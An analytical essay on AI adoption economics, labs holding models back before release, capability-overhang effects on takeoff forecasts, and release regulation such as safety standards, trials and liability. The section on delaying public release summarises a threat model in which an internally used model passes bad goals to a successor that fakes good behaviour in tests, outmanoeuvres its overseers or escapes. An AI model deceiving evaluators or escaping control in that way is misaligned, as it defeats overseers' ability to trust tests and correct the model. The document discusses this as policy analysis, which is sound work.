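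Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but, if it is harmful, also does damage of 3. The periods count equally. If people can discover the harm only through use, wider use makes discovery more likely, and full adoption makes it certain. Laboratory tests, by contrast, have a 50% chance of finding it however many organisations use AI. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period, calculated from the payoffs in Gans's model. (The 2024 draft has algebra slips in two formulas, but they don't change the pattern.)

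| How people discover harm | Can they undo adoption? | Adoption if the chance of harm is 30% | Adoption if the chance of harm is 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can't before the second period | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | 58% | 44% |
| Through laboratory tests | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Through laboratory tests | No | 0% | 0% |

At 36%, AI does slightly more harm than good on average. If people can learn only through use and can stop afterwards, they should still adopt it everywhere, because they will keep it only if it proves safe. If they can't stop, they should adopt it only partially, which may reveal the harm without exposing everyone. When laboratory tests can find the harm, people learn nothing extra from early use, so they should wait unless AI already looks beneficial and they can undo adoption.

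Gans argues that laboratory tests may miss harms that depend on how people respond. For example, a test could show that AI makes homework harder to grade, but not how it will change students' motivation or how they learn over several years. Schools might also find it hard to stop using AI once they have adopted it, which is an argument for introducing it in a few schools first.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion by assuming that society learns about a technology's risks as time passes, however little it uses the technology. In their model, a new technology may or may not lead to a disaster, and each year without one makes the technology look safer. If a disaster does occur, some sectors will be unable to stop using the technology.

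The sectors that would do the least damage should therefore adopt first, and sectors that would do more damage can follow as the estimated chance of disaster falls. Each time that chance halves, the damage that society should risk roughly doubles, so adoption speeds up.

In the paper's example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and half of the sectors using it could not return to the old technology after a disaster. The damage in each sector would be one to five times what the sector produces with the new technology. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The table, calculated from the paper's formula, shows the best level of adoption if no disaster has happened.

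| Years since the technology appeared | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

Faster improvement eventually calls for slower adoption, because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. If benefits grow at 3.8% and are discounted at the example's 4%, society loses little by postponing them. This result requires large damages, and it reverses if a disaster would cost less than the technology produces.

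With 2.6% growth, no sector should adopt for about the first 18 years. If Gans is right that many harms appear only in use, society would learn almost nothing about them during those years, and waiting would be a poor plan. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that learning from use could justify early experiments in a few sectors. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a social version of a pilot, in which a regulator can require a limited trial before deciding whether to allow or withdraw an AI system.

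In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated firms adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage that adoption causes. Slow adoption in practice could therefore mean that firms see little to gain, rather than that they are being as careful as would be best for society.

### Have new models set off waves of adoption?

Official surveys show adoption rising steadily, with few signs of sudden jumps. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses reported using AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In Britain, the share of businesses with ten or more employees that used AI rose steadily from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics.

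The American figures jump in November 2025, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new models, but the Census Bureau also changed its question that month. It had asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services" and now asked about any business function. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) shows that the reported rate rose by 159% in manufacturing and by 47% in professional services between the two versions. The larger rise in manufacturing is probably due to office work that the old question missed, rather than to factories adopting AI that much faster than consultants in a few weeks.

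Growth measured by the old question slowed in the second quarter of 2025, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3. The model may still have had an effect, because firms may take months to install a model, which would spread out any response.

A US Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison, reported by TechInformed, found that AI use did not regularly exceed firms' own expectations, as it would if new models regularly caused surprise waves of adoption. In late 2023, firms' answers implied that the number of firms using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

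New firms and individual workers may be exceptions. Allen cites research that found a jump in the number of new AI-related businesses in 2023, after ChatGPT's launch. New firms have no old systems to replace, so they can respond faster. In a survey of American workers, the share using generative AI for work reached 41% in November 2025, after its fastest quarterly growth since the survey began in August 2024. Employees can easily start or stop using a chatbot, so they have less reason to wait than a firm that must rebuild a process around it.

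### Why organisations don't use AI

Few of the reasons firms give for not using AI suggest that they are waiting for a better model. In *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, Smith reports that 63% of the state's businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months said it did not apply to their work. Firms could choose several answers, and 22% cited lack of knowledge, 22% privacy or security, 7% cost and 6% a lack of skilled workers. North Carolina's rates of current and planned AI use are close to the national averages.

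"Not applicable" can mean that a roofing company has correctly judged that today's models do little for it, or that it has never looked. A better model might change the company's mind in the first case, and training might change it in the second. Either way, the company is not postponing a step that it already expects to be profitable.

Firms that have considered AI more often mention practical obstacles. BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* (2026) reports that three of the four most common reasons in Eurostat data concern skills, the law and data protection. Of these, legal doubt fits the option account best, because a firm may sensibly wait for a rule that will soon settle it. Many larger Australian firms had trouble finding workers such as data engineers, according to AAP's *The roles expected to be in hot demand from AI boom*, which reports on a central bank survey.

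Some businesses respond to a shortage of skills by training staff rather than just waiting. In the ONS survey, 62% of British businesses that named lack of expertise as a barrier were training staff in AI, compared with 26% of those that reported no barriers. Like the pilot in Tewari's model, training can make a later deployment more valuable. But 41% of businesses reported no barriers, and in the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, most businesses said their concerns did not prevent or delay deployment.

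The most direct evidence for deliberate waiting comes from financial data. Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* that ChatGPT's release gave firms a real option to restructure their workforces. Tewari cites their finding that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI invested less after the release, which Gandhi and colleagues attribute partly to the value of waiting. However, these firms also faced higher borrowing costs, which can reduce investment even if waiting has no value.

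### How much of the unused capability reflects waiting?

Census Bureau figures allow a rough estimate of how many firms might be waiting. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* gives the national results: 17.9% of firms used AI, 21.6% expected to use it within six months and 22.2% were unsure. If current users expected to continue, about 4% of firms planned to start. These firms and the unsure ones make up about 26% of all businesses, or a little under a third of those that did not report using AI.

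The true share is probably much lower, since many unsure firms may not have thought about AI. The estimate leaves out firms that intend to wait longer than six months, because they would have answered "no". But if the reasons given by North Carolina firms are typical, most firms that answered "no" think AI doesn't apply to them.

Much of the unused capability is inside organisations that have already adopted AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of American firms using AI applied it in no more than three business functions, such as marketing or IT. Among British adopters with at least ten employees, only 10% told the ONS that they used AI extensively. The average number of AI technologies per adopter rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 in almost three years.

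Some of this limited use may come from pilots that firms plan to expand. If so, those firms should move from a few uses to many once their pilots succeed or a better model arrives. The surveys do not follow individual projects, so they cannot show how often this happens. They also mostly leave out public bodies, which may have stronger reasons to wait because they often find it hard to withdraw a service that people depend on.

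On this evidence, deliberate waiting explains less than half of the capability that organisations leave unused, and probably much less. Lack of an obvious use, limited knowledge and the work of changing an organisation explain more. A better test would be to ask firms whether they would adopt today's model if they knew that no better one was coming. Only those that said yes would be waiting for improvement.

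## Capability overhang and forecasts of AI takeoff

Forecasters judge the pace of AI mostly from public models. If labs hold models back for longer, or stop holding them back, the apparent pace changes even if progress inside the labs doesn't. Holding models back for longer also leaves more unreleased capability, which some people consider dangerous and others useful.

### What holding back does to the public record

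Suppose the length of tasks that a lab's best internal model can complete doubles every d months, and the lab holds each model for L months. On the day of a release, the internal-public gap is:

Gap = 2^(L/d)

If the doubling time d is four months, a two-month hold means the internal model can handle tasks 1.4 times as long as the public one, and an eight-month hold means tasks four times as long. Halving the doubling time has the same effect as doubling the hold.

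The gap grows between releases. If the lab improves its internal model continuously, holds each model for two months and releases one every four months, the gap is 1.4 just after a release and 2.8 just before the next.

If a lab holds every model for the same length of time before release, the public record lags the lab's internal progress but has the same slope. In the example below, the length of task that the lab's internal models can complete doubles every four months, but the hold lengthens steadily from two months to eight.

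| Month | Task length, internal model | Holding period | Task length, public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 2 months | 7 hours |
| 8 | 40 hours | 4 months | 20 hours |
| 16 | 160 hours | 6 months | 57 hours |
| 24 | 640 hours | 8 months | 160 hours |
| 24, after the lab returns to a two-month hold | 640 hours | 2 months | 453 hours |

For two years, outsiders see a doubling every 5.3 months and may conclude that progress is slower than it is. Then the public task length nearly triples in a day, although nothing has changed inside the lab. In general, if the hold lengthens by g months every month, the public doubling time is d/(1 − g), where d is the doubling time inside the lab.

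According to Metavert, METR's estimate of the current doubling time was about 129 days in October 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The table applies these figures to Buck and Anders's estimate of how far ahead company insiders can see, the hold on a Mythos-level model, and the time between GPT-4's pretraining and its release.

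| Holding period | Doubling every 7 months | Every 158 days | Every 129 days | Every 104 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 15 weeks | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

A hold as long as GPT-4's would therefore produce a gap of about three today, compared with two at the older pace. These figures are rough. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. Also, a model that handles tasks 1.8 times as long isn't necessarily 1.8 times as useful. At the ECI's recent pace of about 14 points a year, a 15-week hold corresponds to about 4 points.

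The gap could grow much faster during a takeoff. Buck and Anders point out that a two-month lead could then represent far more information than it does now. If AI made overall progress five times as fast, a 129-day doubling would take 26 days, and a two-month hold would produce a fivefold gap. Holds might also lengthen. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of that scenario's writers, predicts that companies will release few new models during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, because they would rather spend the resources on speeding up progress.

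### The dispute over delaying public release

The essay *Beware delaying public deployment*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tentatively recommends that labs not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. Its main concern is that an AI, or a few people who control one, could take over.

The argument starts with a lab that uses a model internally to automate AI research. The model helps build a more capable successor, which the lab tests before public release. If the first model had bad goals, it may already have passed them on. The successor might be able to fake good behaviour in the tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to keep it private, or escape. Competition would also push the lab to release something so useful. A check before internal use would therefore be more valuable than one before public release, which could come too late.

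Delay also means that fewer outsiders can study the best models or use them for safety research, and that the public has less warning of what is coming. Meanwhile, the lab has abilities that nobody else has. The essay argues that giving access to selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public release. For models that can nearly automate AI research, it favors releasing them publicly before the lab uses them for that research.

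*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, shows how this might happen. In January 2027, a leading company called OpenBrain decides not to release its new model, Agent-2. It cites the dangers, but it also wants to concentrate on its own research. By March, its next model can code better than any human. In May, most officials, academics and journalists still underestimate the pace of progress, partly because so few people have used the latest models. Britain's AI institute doesn't know about these models because OpenBrain had promised to share models before "deployment", which it defined as external deployment only.

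In July, rivals release models that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of its newer model, and the public sees a sudden jump in capability. The scenario explores a possible future, so it illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it.

The essay considers the objection that public release lets rivals use a model for their own research or train their systems on its answers, which speeds up AI development and shrinks the leader's lead. It calls this plausibly the biggest drawback, but guesses that the benefits are larger. A lab could also block the use of its public model for advanced AI research.

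Release could also help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The essay considers the risk of catastrophe from Mythos-level models quite low, but accepts that delaying the first truly dangerous models would probably reduce misuse in the short term. It finds the effect of delay over one to five years unclear, because public release also helps people understand the risks and lets more defenders prepare. The effect may differ between biology and cybersecurity. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests with less harm to defenders.

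A lab could try to keep publicly available models permanently well behind its best ones, so that defenders always had much better models than attackers. According to the essay, this would be expensive and require discipline. If the public later got a much better model all at once, people would be less prepared than if they had seen each improvement.

OpenAI has long made a related argument for what it calls iterative deployment. It says that people and institutions can adapt more easily to a series of modest improvements than to one large one, and that it learns from each release about problems its tests missed. OpenAI also earns money from each release, so the argument suits its commercial interests. But the argument is about the size of the steps, and a lab can release models in small steps while staying far ahead of the public. If a lab released a slightly better model every month but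 held each one for eight months first, the public would see smooth progress that was eight months out of date.

The case for delaying a release is that defenders need time, as in the "adaptation buffer" that AI Frontiers proposes. *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE at the University of Maryland, describes the explicit goal of Project Glasswing as letting defenders get ahead. A delay helps defenders only if they get access first, as in Landolt and colleagues' model.

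Other developers limit how long such a head start can last. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. If that lag applied to hacking ability and did not depend on the closed model's release, holding the model back for more than four months would give defenders little extra protection. But the average can mislead. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, notes that a four-month lag implied that a Chinese model as capable as Mythos Preview should already exist, which seemed to be false.

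The two sides disagree partly because they worry about different dangers. A few partners who maintain widely used software can protect everyone who installs their patches, so restricting access can work well against cyberattacks. Restricting access does much less to inform the public or spread power. The essay's argument is therefore most convincing when a lab secretly uses a model to speed up its own research for a long time. It is weaker when a lab announces that it is holding a model back briefly and uses the time to fix specific flaws.

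A company can also reduce the harm from holding back a model by publishing information about it. Anthropic described Mythos in a 244-page system card while keeping the model private, whereas OpenBrain told almost nobody about Agent-2. The essay's counterargument is that people need to use a model to understand what it can do. But a government is still better off knowing the test results than not knowing the model exists. AI Frontiers proposes that the US government require companies to report on their most capable internal models and expand its own voluntary testing to earlier stages of development.

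### Would a pause store up a leap?

A different argument concerns computing power: chips would pile up during a pause in AI development, and capability might leap when the pause ended.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term in its original sense as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. Many more systems could then quickly follow the first. The pause argument is a little different because developers also use the extra hardware to train a more capable system.

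The size of the possible leap depends on what the pause covers. Suppose a lab's computing power normally triples every year, and a pause lasts two years:

- If chips keep improving at the usual rate but AI research stops, the lab can train its next model with nine times as much computing power.
- If small-scale research continues and makes training three times as efficient each year, the next run is equivalent to one with 81 times as much computing power.
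- If research stops and lower demand cuts the growth in computing power to 1.5 times a year, the increase is only 2.25 times.

A ban on only the largest training runs could therefore create more overhang than a ban on all AI research. Very short pauses create little overhang. At the same rate of growth, an 11-day pause like OpenAI's in September 2026 would add about 3%.

Even the largest of these leaps would only bring the lab to where it would have been without the pause. The concern is that progress would arrive too quickly, giving safety researchers and everyone else less time with each generation of models.

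AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from a database with 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies. A good example would show steady progress, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend, driven by inputs that had improved in the meantime. AI Impacts found no good examples.

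The closest example of an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when industry turned to war production, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. By then, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once someone put one in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it did not quite return to the old trend before stalling again. Few people spent much money on land speed records, so an earlier attempt with a jet engine might have been possible if the record had mattered more.

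Fibre-optic cables fit the expected shape better, with a pause followed by a rapid return to the trend. However, the pause had a technical cause. Most new generations of cable needed one major change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it took longer and brought a larger improvement. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts when engineers found new designs. These cases show that technologies can progress unevenly, but they provide little evidence about pauses that governments impose.

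AI Impacts suggests several reasons why leaps after a pause are rare:

- **Bans seldom end completely.** In 1974, scientists paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. When the pause ended a year later, strict guidelines replaced it, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the pause.
- **Money and people leave.** Investors can return quickly after a ban, but students who chose other careers cannot.
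- **Suppliers lose a customer.** AI is a major market for advanced chips, so a pause could slow improvements in the chips themselves.

These reasons apply best to a long ban on the whole field. If labs paused only the training of larger models, they would still need chips to serve their existing customers, and their researchers would have less reason to leave.

The several hundred graphs of other technologies are also weaker evidence than their number might suggest, because outside events interrupted only some of those technologies, and fewer still depended on an input that kept improving during the interruption. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts post also objects that the main obstacle for many technologies is research into the technology itself, which a pause stops, while for AI it may be computing power, which would keep getting cheaper. The search gives reason to doubt that a leap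 normally follows a pause, but it cannot rule one out for AI.

The possibility of a leap does not by itself settle whether to pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes the claim that a pause would do net harm from the weaker claim that it would help less than people expect. If a two-year pause gave safety researchers useful time and the catch-up then took one year, the leap would cancel some of the benefit, but perhaps not all. The outcome would depend on how much the researchers could learn without more advanced models.

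Racing ahead would not remove the overhang. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that opposes building superhuman AI, points out that training an AI can take far more hardware than running it. When training ends, the developer can use the same hardware to run many copies, whether or not there has been a pause.

Slow progress could have a similar effect to a pause. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that if AI takes longer to reach the key milestones, the later takeoff should be extremely fast, because so much computing power will have accumulated by then. In the group's own model, however, earlier milestones tend to bring faster takeoffs, because the conditions that make AI research easy to automate speed up progress both before and after the milestones. Kokotajlo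 was unsure whether this was correct.

### How takeoff models treat unreleased systems

The forecast behind *AI 2027* predicted when the leading company would have a superhuman coder internally. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's results for public models, which come with public release dates. If the company's internal models were three months ahead of its public ones, a simple extrapolation would put the internal milestone three months too late.

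The forecasters did mention the gap between training a model and releasing it, but drew the wrong conclusion. They noted rumours that OpenAI had released GPT-4 seven months after pretraining, while xAI had released Grok 3 after only one, and argued that this shrinking gap was a reason to expect the trend in task length to accelerate. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, showed that it was a reason to expect the trend to slow.

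If labs cut the time they hold models before release from seven months to one over two years, the public sees 30 months of internal progress in 24 months. If public task lengths double every four months over that period, task lengths inside the labs are doubling every five. Part of the apparent speed comes from labs releasing models sooner, and that contribution must end when there is no hold left to cut. titotal added that GPT-4 probably improved during its seven-month hold, so a forecaster cannot simply date its final score to the end of pretraining.

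The argument was a small error compared with others in the forecast, and the AI Futures Project dropped it. According to the project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, all the corrections and improvements together moved one version's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029.

The group's newer model, from December 2025, forecasts when AI will automate coding and how fast it will improve afterwards. Its milestones are defined by what AI can do, whether or not it has been publicly released. Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence within one year, and a 60% chance within three. If the takeoff lasted one year and the lab held each model for six months before release, the best public model would be only halfway through the takeoff when the lab reached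 superintelligence.

The August 2026 update relies less on tests of public models. Its preferred measure is coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the update tracks uplift minus 1. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months.

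Mythos Preview was unusually advanced for its date, so the update adjusts this figure by dating the model to when the long-term trend would have reached the same score. This lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo's own estimate is five months, partly out of respect for other researchers' judgement.

This choice has a large effect on the forecast. Kokotajlo estimates that current uplift is 2 and that coding will be fully automated when uplift reaches 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. That would take 21 months if each doubling takes five months, 15 months if it takes 3.5, and less than nine months if it takes two. Changing the date assigned to one internal model can therefore shift the forecast by half a year or more. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them, but this distorts the trend only if the bias changes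 over time.

The update also estimates public and internal uplift separately when comparing *AI 2027* with reality, instead of using one number for both, as before. It adds a delay inside the lab too, because a new algorithm does not improve the lab's best model until the lab has trained a model with it. This delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model is based on computing power rather than release dates. As the AI Futures Project describes it, the model first estimates how much computing power it would take to train human-level AI, using comparisons with the brain. It divides AI research into many tasks and assumes that AI can do more of them as effective computing power grows, meaning the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The automated research then improves the software, which allows AI to do still more tasks.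 The speed of takeoff depends heavily on how much effective computing power must grow for AI to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them.

Holding back a finished model does not change any step in this calculation, but it could affect the inputs, because outsiders usually estimate software efficiency from published models. Errors in the inputs can change the forecast substantially. The forecasting model originally predicted human-level AI in about 2040, but according to the AI Futures Project, correcting some key inputs brings the date forward to about 2030.

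### Correcting a forecast for the gap

A forecaster can start by replacing release dates with dates of internal use where labs disclose them. Anthropic's system card for Mythos, for example, gives the date when staff began using it. The capability score and the date must belong to the same version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger one that partners received in April. Pairing the April version's score with the February date of internal use would overstate the capabilities Anthropic had in February.

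Results from unreleased models provide another check. In August 2025, AI Frontiers noted that OpenAI had an internal model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but would not be released for months. Anyone who tracked only public models would have dated this ability too late. Such results are best treated as a minimum for what labs can do in one field, since labs choose which successes to announce and may have used far more computing power to achieve them than a public product could use.

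A forecaster who has no internal date can try a range of holds, such as one to seven months, and report how much the answer changes. The correction to the trend's slope is usually small. METR's 129-day doubling time becomes 118 days inside the labs if holds have been lengthening by one month a year, and 140 days if they have been shortening at the same rate. Both figures are well within METR's range of uncertainty. Holds would have to lengthen by more than about 2.3 months every year to push the estimate below that range.

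The correction matters more for estimating what labs have today. METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public, and its testing usually takes at least one or two weeks. A forecaster who treats the latest published result as the frontier is therefore behind by the holding period, the testing time and the time since the release.

### A burst of releases or a takeoff?

A fast takeoff requires a burst in capability inside the labs. If a lab releases several stored models in a week, the public record shows a jump in capability, but the lab may have finished the models at even intervals.

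Mythos Preview is a better candidate for a real burst, because Anthropic published its score without releasing the model to the public. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines Anthropic's version of the ECI. The score rose by about 8 points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Mythos, a gain that had previously taken about six months. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend.

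The size of the acceleration depends heavily on where the new trend begins. Growth becomes 1.9 times as fast if the trend begins with Opus 4.5 and 4.3 times as fast if it begins one model later. So few models follow either starting point that neither figure is strong evidence about whether the faster pace will last.

Holding Mythos back also made Anthropic's public progress look smoother. If Opus 4.6 was on the old trend, Mythos was about 5 points above that trend when it was announced. Fable 5, a public model of roughly the same capability, came out nine weeks later. By then the trend line had risen by nearly 3 points, so the same score was only about half as far above it. Holding models back can therefore hide a burst in capability as well as create the appearance of one.

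A takeoff requires more than one jump. In the fastest scenarios, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes less time than the last. The model behind *AI 2027* assumed that each doubling would take about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first took four months, four doublings would take about ten months. In the median case of the December 2025 model, with better research judgement as the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If the first again took four months, four would take more than 21 months. But in 38% of that model's simulations, the doublings get faster.

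Forecasters need several consecutive, dated internal results to tell these cases apart. Public models would eventually show the same pattern, but a hold could delay the warning considerably. In the faster case, with a constant six-month hold, the public would see the result of the first doubling in month ten, just as the lab was finishing its fourth.

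## How testing and release rules change the timing of releases

The US government delayed Fable and GPT-5.6 through one-off decisions that the labs could not plan for. Labs can adjust their release dates to a standing rule because they know about it in advance. Such a rule can put several launches on the same day even if it adds little delay, and a longer delay doesn't necessarily make labs release together.

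### A minimum safety standard

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, compares several rules in a model of two labs that race to release similar products. The longer a lab works on its AI model, the better and safer it becomes. In the main example, a lab that releases after t years earns:

s × (1 − e^(−t)) × e^(−0.1t)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the lab's market share: 70% if it releases first, 30% if it releases second and 50% if both release together.
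- 1 − e^(−t) is the quality of its model, which rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1.
- e^(−0.1t) discounts later earnings by 10% a year. (Qi gives no unit of time, but years fit this rate.)

A lab with no rival would release after 2.40 years, at 91% of the maximum quality. With a rival, the first release comes after only 0.38 years, at 32%. Neither lab counts the harm that a poor model does to other people. When Qi includes this harm, the best release time for society is 2.64 years, and a rule that bans the release of any model below 93% quality produces that timing.

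The equations in Qi's model imply that without a rule, one lab would release after 0.38 years and the other about two years later, much as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model of technology adoption. Once one lab has released, the other does best to keep working until 2.40 years, and each then earns 0.215. If both released after 0.38 years, they would split the market and earn only 0.153 each. Qi nevertheless concludes that both would release after 0.38 years, and presents this as a prediction that AI releases will cluster. Qi cites the launches of November 2025 as confirmation, but counts of release dates show no more clusters of that kind than chance would produce.

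In this model, the standard causes the burst. Once both labs reach 93% quality, waiting longer only costs them money, so they release on the same day. A much weaker standard has the same effect if it requires more than about 46% quality. The burst depends on the labs improving at the same speed. If one lab is a fifth slower, it meets the 93% standard about eight months after its rival.

Promises to wait would have no effect in this example unless someone could enforce them. With enforcement, they would work almost as well as the standard, and both labs would again release together, after 2.40 years.

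The standard works this well in Qi's model because the regulator can measure safety and knows how much to require. Qi notes that European bodies have repeatedly missed their deadlines for writing technical standards, and that a standard nobody can define may only delay releases. Publishing the final text could then settle a doubt that several labs share and lead them to release a backlog of finished models.

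### A fixed waiting period

Qi claims that AI becomes less safe if labs must wait a set time between announcing that a model is finished and releasing it. Qi assumes that a lab cannot change the model after the announcement, and compares this with drug regulation, where a company cannot reformulate a drug during the review. According to Qi, if the wait were 0.19 years, labs would announce after 0.19 years instead of 0.38 so that they could still release on the original date. Quality at release would fall from 32% to 17%.

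The claim holds only if models are frozen during the wait. If labs could keep improving their models during that time, quality would depend only on the release date. Qi expects models would then come out later and be better. But a lab could also announce early, keep working and release on the date it had already planned, and a short wait would then have no effect.

Even with the freeze, the result does not follow from Qi's equations. The wait postpones both labs' earnings by the same amount of time, which reduces the rewards for going first and second by the same percentage, so neither lab has a new reason to hurry. The length of the wait cancels out of the paper's condition for the announcement date. The first lab should therefore announce after 0.38 years, as before, and release a model of the same quality after 0.57 years.

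In an extension of the model, Qi sketches another way a freeze could do harm. If quality changes unpredictably, a lab that commits to a release before the wait cannot respond to what happens during it. As in the earlier single-lab example, waiting is worthwhile only if the lab can learn something and still cancel the release. A compulsory wait makes sense when someone uses the time to test the AI model or, as with Project Glasswing, to repair software.

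Once a fixed waiting period is in force, it delays every release equally and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. It could cause a burst of releases just before it starts, if labs rush out models under the old rules.

### Approving a trial before a full release

A regulator can also decide in two steps. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the regulator allows a full release immediately if the expected harm is small enough. Otherwise, it limits how many people can use the system in a trial, and then approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it.

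For example, suppose a system brings society a benefit of 100 in each of two periods if it is sound, but a harm of 300 in each if it is flawed. The regulator thinks both are equally likely, so a full release would do an average net harm of 100 in the first period. A larger trial is more likely to show whether the system is sound. If the chance of finding out is the square root of the share of users in the trial, the best trial covers 6.25% of users and has a 25% chance of finding out. On average, it does a net harm of 6.25 in the first period and brings a benefit of 12.5 in the second, because the regulator can then approve the system if the trial has shown it is sound.

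If the developer is more optimistic and puts the chance of a flaw at 40%, it would want a trial with 25% of users, even if it had to pay for all the harm. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because it can impose the 6.25% limit on every developer. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this advantage makes the two-step rule better than the best simple tax.

They leave out the fixed cost of running a trial, and note that with it, some systems would get neither a trial nor a release. In the example, this happens if the trial costs more than 6.25.

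The rule also assumes that the developer can withdraw the system. For releases that nobody can undo, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend allowing a system if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, and banning it otherwise. But they reach this result by giving the second period no weight, which also removes any benefit from learning, so the result can't show whether a regulator should make a lab run more tests before it publishes a model's weights.

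When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their work, many people thought it implausible that a firm would limit its own release to learn about risks to society. The researchers now cite Project Glasswing as an example of a firm doing this. Their model has a single developer, so it makes no prediction about bunching across labs.

### The cost of testing every release

A compulsory test adds to the fixed cost of a release, which gives a lab a reason to save up improvements and release less often. In the earlier formula, a lab releases every four months if its fixed cost is 8. If a test adds 10 to that cost, the best interval becomes six months, and each release contains 50% more improvement.

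One remedy is to exempt small updates, but a lab could then make a large change through a series of small, untested ones. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) limits this risk. It lets labs skip outside tests for a model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", which must have passed through a full assessment or been on the market before the Code came out. Labs must compare each update with that reference, not just with the previous update, so small changes shouldn't add up unnoticed. The exemption is narrow, because the new model generally can't score higher than the reference model on basic capability tests. It helps a lab that releases a cheaper version of an old model much more than one that releases a slightly better model every month.

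The other remedy is to test continuously. If the lab pays for tests by the month, the bill doesn't depend on how often it releases, and the best interval returns to four months. In the example, the lab would prefer this as long as continuous testing cost less than 2 a month.

The Code combines both approaches. Labs run lighter tests at points they choose during development, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power. They must complete a full assessment before the model goes on the market and before they release a deliberate change that undermines the earlier case for its safety. They can reuse any parts of earlier assessments that still apply, which reduces the testing needed for frequent releases.

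### Liability for harm

Liability sets no release dates, so it gives labs no direct reason to release together. It affects a lab's decision to wait by making the lab bear more of the harm from a flawed AI model. In the single-lab example, the lab gained almost nothing by waiting when most of the loss fell on others. In the models by Tan and by Choi and colleagues, liability can also discourage a race.

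In Qi's model, a charge equal to the harm from each release delays the first release from 0.38 to 0.78 years. This is still much earlier than 2.64 years, because releasing first remains advantageous.

Liability also works poorly when a lab underestimates the danger. Suppose the lab in the single-lab example is liable for all damage but puts the chance of a flaw at 10%, while the regulator puts it at 30%. The lab expects to earn 75 by releasing now and 72 by waiting, so it releases. By the regulator's estimate, releasing now is worth 25 and waiting 56. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a charge paid in advance could correct this only if the regulator knew what each developer believed. The correct charge is higher for optimists, so they would pretend to be pessimists. Liability is even weaker when the possible damage exceeds what the developer can pay.

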